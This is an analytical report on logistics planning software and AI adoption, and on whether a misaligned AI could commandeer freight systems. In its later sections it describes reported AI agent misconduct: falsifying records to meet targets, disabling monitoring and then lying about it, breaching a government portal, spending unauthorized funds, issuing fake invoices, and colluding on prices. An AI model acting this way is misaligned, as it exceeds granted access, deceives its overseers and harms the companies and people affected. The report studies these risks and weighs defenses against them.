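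The claim is best supported in routing, where UPS and Walmart both rely on heuristics. INFORMS (2016), the professional society for operations research, described commercial routing packages as tools for solving versions of the vehicle routing problem, and noted that companies usually plan routes in advance and carry them out unchanged. None of the routing systems in the table uses a learned policy, which is consistent with the mediocre results of neural solvers on public problems. But many fleets may not use routing software at all. CMOtech quotes research by the website Tech.co in which only 58% of US fleets used route optimization.

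People still did the load planning at one parcel carrier, although a solver could help. *Optimization-based Learning for Outbound Load Planning in Parcel Delivery Service Networks* (Ojha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes work with the carrier, which has more than 1,000 terminals and handles millions of packages a day. The carrier's standing plan assumes average volumes. When the forecast for a particular day differs, planners typically change the number of trailers by hand, using the latest estimates and their own experience.

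A standard MIP was impractical for this job because many plans tie for best. Suppose some parcels can travel through either of two terminals, and the trailers to both have room. Both plans need the same number of trailers, so the solver may return either, and a tiny change in volume can make it switch. Planners then see a very different plan for nearly the same day, and they trust the software less. Ojha and colleagues made the solver choose, among equally good plans, one close to a reference plan. They also trained a model to predict the number of trailers and used a small MIP to correct its errors. This combination was about ten times faster than the commercial solver and produced plans of similar quality. In their tests, sending some parcels by alternative routes cut the trailer capacity needed by 12% to 15%. The tool was meant to advise planners, and the carrier may have automated more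 since 2023.

The claim is weakest for replenishment, where Alibaba uses a learned policy on a very large scale, although that policy has an old inventory rule built into it.

Companies probably rely on optimization less than these examples suggest. Most of the examples come from businesses large enough to employ specialists, who write papers about systems that worked. Companies that plan routes by hand have little reason to publish anything.

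### Official statistics on AI

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports what businesses do with AI, based on the same survey. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. Of the businesses that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, while distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. The pattern looks similar in the EU, where 20% of companies used AI in 2025 but the share in transportation and storage was generally below 12% (*Artificial intelligence in Europe*, data.europa.eu).

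The two surveys are good evidence that AI was not running most of logistics by early 2026, but they reveal little about whether solvers and heuristics were, because neither survey measures their use separately. A company without AI might use a routing heuristic or have a clerk plan routes by hand.

Trends are also hard to measure. At the start of 2025, about 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, compared with over 20% a year later (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between those dates, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so some of the increase may come from the new wording.

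### Surveys of logistics companies

Several organizations have surveyed managers directly, and most of them sell software or advice on the subject. Blue Yonder and RELEX both sell planning software, and their results appear in SalesTechStar's *Blue Yonder Survey* and RELEX Solutions' *RELEX Report* (2026). Gurobi surveys users of optimization every year. Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG surveyed planning leaders for *Supply Chain Planning 2026*. For *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward*, another BCG team (Weidmann, Distler and colleagues, 2026) worked with the logistics-services company Alpega to survey logistics providers and shippers, the companies whose goods the providers carry. Roy (2026) covers a survey of many industries by S&P Global, which sells market research.

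| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder, in SalesTechStar | Nearly 700 supply-chain professionals in North America and Europe | 45% use machine learning and predictive AI, 24% generative AI and 8% agentic AI |
| RELEX Solutions | 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains, January 2026 | 54% prefer AI to recommend and people to decide; 10% would trust AI to decide fully independently |
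| Gurobi | Users of optimization, 2025 | 81% combine it with machine learning in at least one project |
| Garro and colleagues | More than 180 planning leaders, late 2025 | Over 70% of companies have invested in advanced planning systems; 7% report value from agentic or generative AI |
| Weidmann and colleagues | 84 experts at logistics providers and 98 at shippers, January 2026 | About 10% of providers and 1% of shippers have AI in their core logistics operations |
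| Roy | Organizations in many industries, 2026 | 46% use AI to optimize decisions; 22% have a fully automated deployment |

Some of these surveys define "AI" broadly. Weidmann and colleagues include optimization algorithms for transport planning, and Garro and colleagues include traditional optimization and simulation. A company that plans routes by tabu search could therefore count as an AI user, so higher AI use in such a survey wouldn't show that companies were using heuristics less.

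Blue Yonder's categories are more useful because they separate prediction from agents. Its 45% is probably mostly forecasting models rather than programs that make the plan, since Garro and colleagues found that demand forecasting is the AI application companies most often use at scale. The 8% for agents may already be out of date, because the share using generative AI had doubled in a year.

The RELEX figures measure how much authority people want AI to have, which may differ from how much it has. Roy's 22% comes closer to measuring actual authority, although it covers industries far from logistics. The two results are compatible, because a manager who would never let AI run the whole supply chain might still automate routine restocking. Roy gives stocking from a demand forecast as an example of a decision that is safe to automate. In the same S&P Global survey, only 17% of organizations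 fully trusted their own AI's predictions.

Gurobi's 81% figure is evidence that machine learning often works alongside solvers. It doesn't measure how many companies use optimization, because everyone in the survey already does. In the previous year's edition, which covered 440 commercial users, 41% used optimization for supply-chain planning. Language models were much less common among these users by 2025. Food Logistics' *Survey Reveals How Organizations Harness Optimization and Emerging AI Technologies* reports that only 6% combined them or other generative AI with optimization, while 24% were experimenting.

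The survey by Garro and colleagues casts some doubt on the claim that solvers dominate planning. About one in five leaders chose planning automation and optimization engines as among the technologies that had delivered the most value, roughly the same share as chose AI, while 74% chose dashboards and reports. However, 52% chose inventory optimization and 52% chose supply planning and scheduling, both of which often contain a solver or heuristic that the user never sees. The survey's list mixed techniques with the jobs they do, so the results don't show which technique is more common.

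### Why the percentages can mislead

Inbound Logistics (2025) reports that 96% of 616 shippers and logistics providers in North America and Europe used generative AI in their operations, four times the figure from Blue Yonder's survey of similar people. Descartes, another logistics-software company, sponsored the survey. Data entry was one of the top uses, so a company could probably count as a user if its staff had a chatbot fill in forms. Only 17% of the same respondents said their transport processes were fully automated.

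The share of companies that use a system can also differ greatly from the share of freight it handles. Suppose one carrier with 900 trucks plans its routes with a heuristic, while 100 firms with one truck each plan by hand. About 1% of the companies use a heuristic, but it routes 90% of the trucks. US data on AI use show a smaller gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts AI use at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

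A survey counts a company once, however many of its decisions are automated. Even the share of freight these systems handle wouldn't be the same as the share of decisions they make, because a company may automate thousands of small reorders and leave one large contract to a manager.

Managers who are interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. RELEX weighted its results by the size of each country's economy, which corrects for too many respondents from one country but not for too many AI enthusiasts. Sponsors can benefit from either high or low adoption figures, because high figures can convince customers that they are falling behind and low ones suggest a large market still to win. Blue Yonder's 8% is somewhat more believable because the company sells agents and could have benefited from a higher number.

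### Spreadsheets and manual planning

The main alternative to solvers and heuristics may be a person using a spreadsheet. In March 2026, inFlow Inventory, which sells inventory software, surveyed 400 warehouse and operations professionals recruited through online panels. *81% of Inventory Operators Want AI. Only 11% Are Using It* (2026) reports that 85% used spreadsheets as a primary inventory tool and 74% as their only or main system. Among companies with at least 500 employees, 53% operated mainly on spreadsheets. Only 11% of respondents used any AI tool in their daily work.

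Other surveys agree, though all of them have weaknesses:

- AbcSupplyChain's *Why 81% of Companies Still Run Their S&OP Process in Excel* surveyed 164 people who work on sales and operations planning, the regular process by which a company agrees on one plan for demand and supply. The sample spans 54 countries but is small.
- For network design, the software vendor Log-hub found that the vast majority of companies rely on Excel, partly integrated systems or improvised tools, as Food Logistics' *Majority of Supply Chain Professionals Still Use Manual Spreadsheets* reports. Walmart's MIPs may therefore be unusual.
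- Blue Ridge (2026), a planning vendor, found that most organizations plan with spreadsheets and the systems that store their business records, rather than with dedicated planning software.
- In transport, about 18% of shippers had no transportation management system and about 25% used no AI, according to Talking Logistics' *AI Today in Transportation Management* (2025). These figures come from a survey of over 230 executives by Transporeon, which sells such systems, as IT Supply Chain's *Transportation Industry at AI Inflection Point as Adoption Accelerates* explains.
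- More than a third of the companies in Descartes' survey relied heavily or mostly on manual processes, according to IT Supply Chain's *Descartes’ 9th Annual Study Finds Transportation Management Reaches Record Strategic Importance*.

Companies that buy better planning software don't always stop planning manually. Garro and colleagues found that only a fraction of the intended planners consistently use advanced planning systems, and that many go back to spreadsheets or older tools. They describe a medical technology company whose system had the wrong lead times and capacity limits and incomplete information about stock. Even with accurate demand figures, it scheduled too much production, so planners had to override it manually. Correcting the inputs and improving the planning process cut the stated demand by about $100 million within months, without hurting service. A survey of installed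 software would have counted the company as a user of advanced planning throughout.

Spreadsheet planning is also hard to classify. One cell may contain a reorder rule, and if the buyer always copies the result into an order, that rule is making the decision. Another cell may contain a number that someone chose from experience. The surveys don't separate these cases, so it's unclear how much spreadsheet planning to count as rules and how much as human judgment.

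### How strong the case is

The evidence is fairly strong that solvers, heuristics and rules make many more routing and planning decisions than learned policies or language-model agents do. Company papers and surveys both support this, despite their different biases. The main exception is replenishment at the largest online retailers. The gap could narrow quickly, but in a November 2025 survey of 140 senior supply-chain leaders, only 17% were pursuing an immediate, transformational redesign of their processes (Gartner, 2026).

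Solvers, heuristics and rules plausibly make most of these decisions for the freight of large carriers and retailers, but this is unproven for logistics as a whole. It may well be false if every company counts equally, because so many small firms plan by hand. A better test would sample shipments and orders, and use system logs to trace what produced each plan and whether anyone changed it.

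## Which of these systems a misaligned AI could commandeer

An AI that wanted to steer the freight of large carriers and retailers would probably have to steer mostly solvers, heuristics and rules, none of which contains a language model. The case that it could do this, and would have a reason to, rests on four premises:

1. The system's output moves goods or money.
2. The AI can change what determines that output, such as the data, the objective, the code or the permissions.
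3. The change survives checks for long enough to matter.
4. The result serves the AI better than buying the service openly.

All four have to be true of the same system. The table's verdicts on each kind of software at a large company are rough judgments, because there seems to be no public case of an AI taking over a logistics system. "Solver" here includes heuristics such as Walmart's Load Planner.

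| System | Does its output move goods or money? | Can the AI change what determines the output? | Would the change survive checks? | Is this better than buying openly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Usually, often after staff review | Yes, with access to the data, objective or constraints | Sometimes, since a proof doesn't cover false inputs | Rarely |
| Rule engine | Often, without review | Yes, with access to a stored number or list | Probably not for long, if anyone audits the rule | Rarely |
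| Forecast | Only through the orders based on it | Yes, with access to the sales data or the model | A small change might, a large one would not | Rarely |
| Learned policy | Yes, where it orders automatically | Yes, through its inputs or its training goals | Possibly, since there is no known best order to compare with | Rarely |
| Agent on a trustworthy model | Depends on its tools | Partly, since the model may refuse | Depends on who reviews its actions | Rarely |
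| Agent on the misaligned model | Depends on its tools | It doesn't need to | Depends on who reviews its actions | More often, since the access comes free |

### Output that moves goods or money

A forecasting model doesn't order or ship anything itself, but raising its forecast by 20 units can add 20 units to an order. A rule engine that offers loads to carriers can commit a company to a price without anyone reviewing it. The simplest software in the chain may therefore be the most able to act without human review.

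Where staff review the output, the protection against a misaligned AI depends heavily on how often they change it. Employees at the European supermarket chain left most proposed orders unchanged. Staff are probably more likely to question a strange route than a strange order quantity, which looks like any other number.

### Access to the inputs

Whether an AI can change a system's inputs depends mainly on the AI's access, and little on the algorithm. Some AIs will have this access legitimately. A language model that writes a company's constraints determines which plans are allowed, and an agent that cleans up sales records affects every forecasting model trained on them. An AI without such access would have to break into the company's systems and then understand them well enough to change the right number.

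In experiments, agents have sometimes misused access of this kind. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 simulated workplaces, five of them in logistics, supply chains or industry. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that conflicted with them.

In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. A screening program, which is a rule engine, admits anyone whose lab result is 10 or lower. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualify, but the instructions call for at least 50 invitations, and the agent can edit the patients' files. One model, Minimax-M2.7, overwrote the results of the other 25 patients and called this a correction of data-entry errors, although nothing suggested that the results were wrong. The screening program still applied its rule correctly,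 but the agent determined who was admitted by changing the data it used.

The share of runs with intentional violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the models were at 25% or above. GPT-5.5 broke the rules even when the instructions only described the result as desirable (25% of runs, compared with 17.5% when they demanded it).

These figures come from a stress test whose scenarios Li and colleagues built with deliberate loopholes, so they don't estimate how often agents misbehave at real companies. Other language models did the grading, and no human verified it. The agents were also pursuing a target that the user had set. An agent that falsifies records to meet its user's target shows that it will corrupt a rule engine's data, but not that it has goals of its own.

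### Checks, and how long a change has to last

Reorder rules are easy to audit, learned inventory policies are not, and a small bias in a forecast can go unnoticed for months.

How long a change must last to do serious harm depends on how soon the decision it affects is replaced. Load Planner constantly makes new routes from new data, so a bad route wastes a day at most. Choosing the wrong winner in a yearly carrier auction can cost the company money until the next auction, and putting a distribution center in the wrong place can do so for decades. Companies therefore have good reason to check their longest-lasting decisions most carefully, even though software makes far more of the short-lived ones.

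Larger changes are also easier to notice. If an AI diverted one of a supermarket chain's 100 trucks, it would gain only that truck. If it diverted 30, many stores would run out of food, and their managers would call to complain the same morning. This is a serious problem for the argument as a whole, because the changes most likely to last would gain the AI very little.

### Why not just hire a truck?

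The weakest premise in the argument for a takeover is that a misaligned AI would do better to commandeer a logistics system than to pay for the service. Almost anyone with money can hire a carrier, and the carrier rarely needs to know what its customer ultimately wants.

Suppose hiring a truck costs \$1,000, and each diverted load has an independent 5% chance of exposing the AI. Diverting 20 loads would save the AI \$20,000, but it would run about a 64% risk ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of being discovered and presumably losing its access. An AI with any honest way to earn \$20,000 would do better to hire the trucks. This conclusion depends on the 5% figure, which is invented. If the chance were 0.1% per load, the risk over 20 loads would be only about 2%, and diverting them would look much more attractive.

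An AI may also be unable to buy what it wants. It may have no money or no way to sign a contract, or it may want goods that suppliers wouldn't sell to it. Or it may want deliveries to fail, which is not a service carriers offer. So the premise that an AI would commandeer logistics systems is most plausible for sabotage and restricted goods, and least plausible for ordinary transport.

A misaligned AI that raised a forecast would put more goods in the company's own warehouse, where they would still belong to the company. That would be useless to an AI that wants the goods for itself, but it might be enough for one that only wants them in a particular place. Extra yogurt would serve few goals, but it is easier to imagine an AI wanting extra computer hardware at a company that runs AI models.

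### Can anyone recruit a solver?

Some people will find the idea of commandeering a solver confused. A solver has no goals, loyalties or understanding of what a truck is, so no argument or promise could persuade it to help an AI.

But a solver also can't refuse. Whoever controls its inputs and objective determines the plan it produces, as the inflated value of shipment A showed. A human dispatcher might have asked why A had become so valuable overnight.

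An agent can also ask such questions or decline the job, at least in principle. Claude Opus 4.7 had no intentional violations in 80 runs of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which suggests that refusal can be a safeguard, but it isn't dependable in other models. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17 runs, even though it identified 14 of them as unethical when the researchers later asked it to judge them.

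The objection is right that an AI that commandeers a solver gains only calculation, not an accomplice. The solver won't look for new opportunities, and it won't keep producing the results the AI wants after someone corrects the data. It also can't choose an option that its model leaves out.

This helps defenders somewhat, because companies have long had to guard against employees who falsify records. A company can have different people edit shipment values and approve plans, and it can log every change. The same controls apply to an AI if the company treats it as a possible culprit and doesn't give it both jobs.

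### An agent that runs on the misaligned model

If the language model inside a logistics agent is misaligned, no takeover is needed, because the company has already connected the model to its records and tools and assigned it work. How much harm the model could do depends mainly on how much authority it has, from answering questions to acting freely, and on who reviews its actions.

Commandeering a system also compares better with buying when the AI is already in place as an agent, because it doesn't have to break into the company. Breaking in takes effort and risks exposure before the AI has gained anything. An agent already in place could still lose its position if someone notices what it is doing.

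An agent's behavior in one role may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues compared two scenarios in which the agent had to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. The models manipulated the data or otherwise broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A company that tested a model as a demand analyst might therefore learn very little about how it would behave as a dispatcher.

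A newer model isn't necessarily safer, either. Across nine product families in the same benchmark, the violation rate fell in five and rose in four. Several of these changes were small enough to be chance, but the rise from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5 was not.

Agents' ordinary mistakes make misalignment harder to recognize. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that planning agents met fewer constraints when tasks grew longer or tools worked badly. Their travel itineraries could look workable and still break requirements the user had stated explicitly. A manager who finds that an agent has scheduled a truck to arrive after its delivery window usually can't tell from the plan alone whether the agent did so by mistake or on purpose.

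One model may also run agents at many companies, so a flaw in the model could appear at all of them. The agents would not necessarily act together. In the Beer Game experiments by Long and colleagues, copies of the same model placed quite different orders in identical situations. But if the model had a consistent preference, many companies' decisions could shift in the same direction without the agents communicating.

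### What agents have done without permission

AI companies have recently published a lot about agents that exceeded their instructions. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent that was supposed to look up public data changed live systems.

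In the case most relevant to making purchases openly, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent someone else's money. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". So an agent without a budget may take what it needs, even when it has no larger plan.

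ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases, in which one agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team and another removed a monitoring connection from a program. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI thinks the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but does not yet have a satisfying explanation. The cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

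A logistics company's agent shouldn't have permission to change the alerts meant to catch it. If a spending alert sits in the same settings as the routing options, an agent with a legitimate reason to edit the routes could also edit the alert.

The best-documented incident is the breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. An internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

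| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept access. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

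Eighty-three days would be enough time to affect thousands of orders, so the delay in finding the breach lends some support to the premise that a change can survive checks. But problems in freight may be noticed sooner. OpenAI found the breach by searching through billions of training and evaluation runs, and the portal kept working in the meantime. In freight, a store will complain if its yogurt doesn't arrive, so no one has to search for the problem.

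Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which the model was told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

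Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That is a high rate, but the task was to break into a simulated network, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. An agent that books trucks would normally have a very different task and more restrictions.

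These incidents show that agents sometimes use access that nobody meant them to have, and that the people responsible may not notice for weeks, though none shows an agent controlling a freight network. Most of the agents whose aims are clear were trying too hard to finish an assigned task. The closest equivalent in logistics would be an agent that is told to get yogurt to a store by eight o'clock and hires a truck without authority. That seems much more likely in the near future than a deliberate takeover.

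### Low risk, for now

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's main reason was the models' limited capabilities. It put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and it considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

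This reassurance may not last long. If models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It added that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

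Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

Both reviews concern catastrophes, not ordinary failures such as misrouted trucks. A model could easily pose a low risk of catastrophe and still be a poor choice for an agent with a large freight budget. On the other hand, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant are less likely to cause catastrophic harm when outside customers use the company's models than when the company uses them internally. A retailer's logistics agent would count as outside use.

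### Trucks, contracts and people

An AI with complete control of a planning system could only reassign the vehicles, drivers and warehouse space that the company already has or can hire, and the drivers would still have to stop at their legal limit on driving hours. If the AI falsified a plan to show 12 tonnes fitting on a 10-tonne truck, the people loading the truck would find out.

Practical details get in the way too. *DeliveryBench* (2025) tested agents delivering food in a simulated city. The agents often overlooked unstated rules, such as keeping ice cream away from hot food, and customers complained. Newer models would probably do better. Still, the test illustrates how many details a plan has to get right for goods to arrive in usable condition, and how quickly recipients notice when it fails.

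Contracts add more obstacles. A carrier can turn down a load, a warehouse can refuse pallets that it didn't order, and a supplier who isn't paid will stop delivering. A company's accountants can compare each invoice with the order and the delivery receipt. An AI that wanted to keep diverted goods would need someone to accept and store them without questioning the delivery much. Sabotage would face fewer of these obstacles, since it only has to stop the goods from arriving. But a company can often undo the damage within days by restoring the data and planning again, unless the delay has already spoiled medicine or food.

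Many drivers would recognize an absurd route, but each driver sees only one route, so a small distortion spread across the network could look normal to all of them. Central planners see more of the network but have less time for each decision. Software companies such as Blue Yonder are also removing confirmation steps, some of which serve as checks.

The largest obstacle to controlling freight in general is the number of separate companies that move it. They use different software, and many small ones plan by hand or in spreadsheets. An AI that took over one retailer's planning system would influence that retailer's freight and perhaps its suppliers' production, but it would have to start again at the next company.

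This protection weakens as more decisions depend on the same few systems. Alibaba already uses a single learned policy for a huge range of products, and many companies buy their planning software from the same few vendors. If companies also run their agents on the same few language models, one misaligned model could operate in many of them at once. It would have only the authority each company had granted it, so the limits companies set now on spending, bookings and access to records will matter more as the models spread.

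## Whether a general-purpose AI could do the same work itself

An AI could imitate a retailer's planning system in two ways. It could plan the deliveries itself, so an AI that can't get into the system might not need to. It could also produce a plan or message that people accept as the system's.

Passing off a false plan takes little skill at planning. Warehouse staff load a truck by whatever plan reaches them through the usual channel, so whether a false plan succeeds depends on how well the company checks that channel. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar attempt with false invoices. The researchers gave seven agents \$300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than \$12,000 for work it hadn't done. The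 researchers voided the invoices immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have paid. The usual checks on invoices work just as well whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Five parts of a planning system

A general-purpose AI would need more than an algorithm to do this work on its own. The table divides a planning system into five parts, using the yogurt deliveries as the example.

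| Part | Example | Can a general-purpose AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Local search for short routes | Yes, free of charge |
| Formulation | The objective, load limits and delivery windows | Increasingly, if someone describes the problem |
| Data | Tomorrow's orders, carriers' rates and contracts | Only for its own goods, unless the company shares its records |
| Calibration to local practice | Knowing that a market blocks one store's loading dock on Saturdays | Only by learning from people on site |
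| Execution authority | Permission to book the truck | No, a person or company has to grant it |

### Free algorithms

Anyone can download good planning software. Google's OR-Tools and NVIDIA's cuOpt use the Apache licence, while the solver HiGHS and the routing package PyVRP use the MIT licence. Both licences allow commercial use without payment or permission. cuOpt does need an NVIDIA graphics chip.

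An AI that used only free software would do somewhat worse on hard mixed-integer programs, because the free solver HiGHS lags behind the best commercial solvers. It would lose very little on routing, where free heuristics come close to the best known plans. A retailer's routing algorithm would therefore do little to stop an AI from doing the same job.

### Why a capable model would call a solver

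A language model could also work out the routes in its own text, without the software. Peran and colleagues write that this approach is limited to about 20 variables, while a solver can handle millions. They cite an analysis in which leading language models wrote formal models of a travelling salesman problem with five stops but used greedy shortcuts when it grew to eight. That increase raises the number of different round trips from 12 to 2,520.

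These figures come from separate studies, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do much better. The inventory experiments by Baek and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they tested every method on the same problems. When deliveries were predictable, the language model did better if it left the final calculation to a standard rule.

Even a model that never made a mistake would have a good reason to call a solver, because the solver needs far less computation. One pass of local search over 1,000 customers compares about 20,000 pairs. If the model needed 50 words per comparison, a single pass would take a million words, and a good heuristic makes thousands of passes. A routing program on a laptop can finish a pass in a fraction of a second. Peran and colleagues likewise expect that even more powerful models may choose to build a tool once and reuse it.

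A solver can also prove that a route is optimal, which a language model can't do just by writing one down. But even a correct answer is weak evidence that the formulation behind it is correct. In one evaluation that Peran and colleagues cite, a model could match the best possible value while including only half of the required constraints. The missing constraints happened not to affect the best plan for that problem, but they might if a company reused the formulation the next day with different orders.

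### Formulation and private data

Agents can already write usable formulations for many business problems, although the results of ORAgentBench and OR-License suggest that they still miss rules. The descriptions and data have to come from somewhere, however. Xie (2026), in *ORPilot*, presents an open-source tool that gets them from the user:

1. An interview agent asks one question at a time until it can state the objective, the decisions and the constraints. The user can correct its summary.
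2. A second agent tells the user which tables of data to supply.
3. A third writes code that turns raw records into the numbers the formulation needs. For example, it can calculate distances from coordinates, or add up single orders into weekly demand.
4. A fourth writes, runs and revises the solver code.

ORPilot can also save the formulation in a format that ordinary software can convert for any of five solver packages. The company could then solve the problem again when its data changes, without calling a language model.

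With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ORPilot solved 75% of the problems in IndustryOR, a benchmark based on industrial cases. That score is hard to interpret, because Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 54% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. If 54% were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score only about 46%, so either the answer key has fewer errors or ORPilot was tested on a corrected version. The benchmark doesn't test the vague descriptions and large data files that ORPilot was designed to handle. Xie also tried ORPilot on three supply-chain problems of realistic size, with promising results, but three are too few to establish how reliable it is.

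ORPilot depends on someone at the company answering its questions and uploading the tables. An outsider would have to guess the missing data. Suppose an AI knows where a supermarket chain's stores are but not what they have ordered, and assumes that each needs 5 pallets. It would send one truck with room for 10 pallets to two stores. If one store needs 6 and the other 5, the orders won't fit, even though the algorithm worked correctly.

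An AI that wants to ship its own goods has a much easier task, because it knows what it wants to send and where, and it can ask carriers for prices. A retailer can protect its own plan by keeping its data private, but that doesn't stop anyone else from planning their own freight. The retailer would still ship more cheaply, because it can fill trucks that serve many stores, while a newcomer with one pallet pays more per kilometre or has to share a truck.

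### Local practice

The clearest failures of calibration come from a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent called Mona in charge of it in April 2026. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and sends instructions to human baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. A better solver wouldn't have prevented either order, because the agent didn't know enough about the kitchen and the menu.

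Older software could easily have prevented other mistakes. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the agent ordered too much bread on some days, missed the ordering deadline on others, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can read at once, since old orders eventually fall outside it. A simple reorder rule avoids this problem because it reads stock levels and open orders from a database. An agent with access to the same database would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

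Staff also correct an agent's plans without telling anyone, which makes the agent look better than it is. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, a clerk sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unwatched. Luna also repeatedly asks the clerk to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Similarly, a warehouse loader might move a pallet that was assigned to the wrong place without reporting the error.

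### Small businesses run by AI

Experiments in which AI runs a whole business test all five parts at once, although on a much smaller scale than a retailer's freight. In the first, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the stock and prices of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell metal cubes below cost.

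Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By then, better tools let the agent see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, and compare suppliers in a web browser. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

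It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and its employees grew tired of haggling. People had to intervene when the agents were about to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which US law forbids. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory. A freight company's customers would have more money at stake and at least as much reason to try to talk an agent into bad deals.

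Simulations allow longer and cheaper tests. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a year. It has to manage stock, negotiate with suppliers who may be dishonest, and cope with late or missing deliveries, so the job resembles restocking yogurt. In results that predate GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of \$15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with \$11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000, roughly four times as much as the best model. That figure does not come from a person playing the game.

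Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulation in which three models ran rival vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. AI agents working for carriers might do the same with freight rates if they could write to each other, although a simulation can't show how often that would happen.

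In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest public models invented and ran 15 online businesses with real money. Each business started with \$1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, email and a browser (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could not contact strangers to sell things, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. The businesses ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026.

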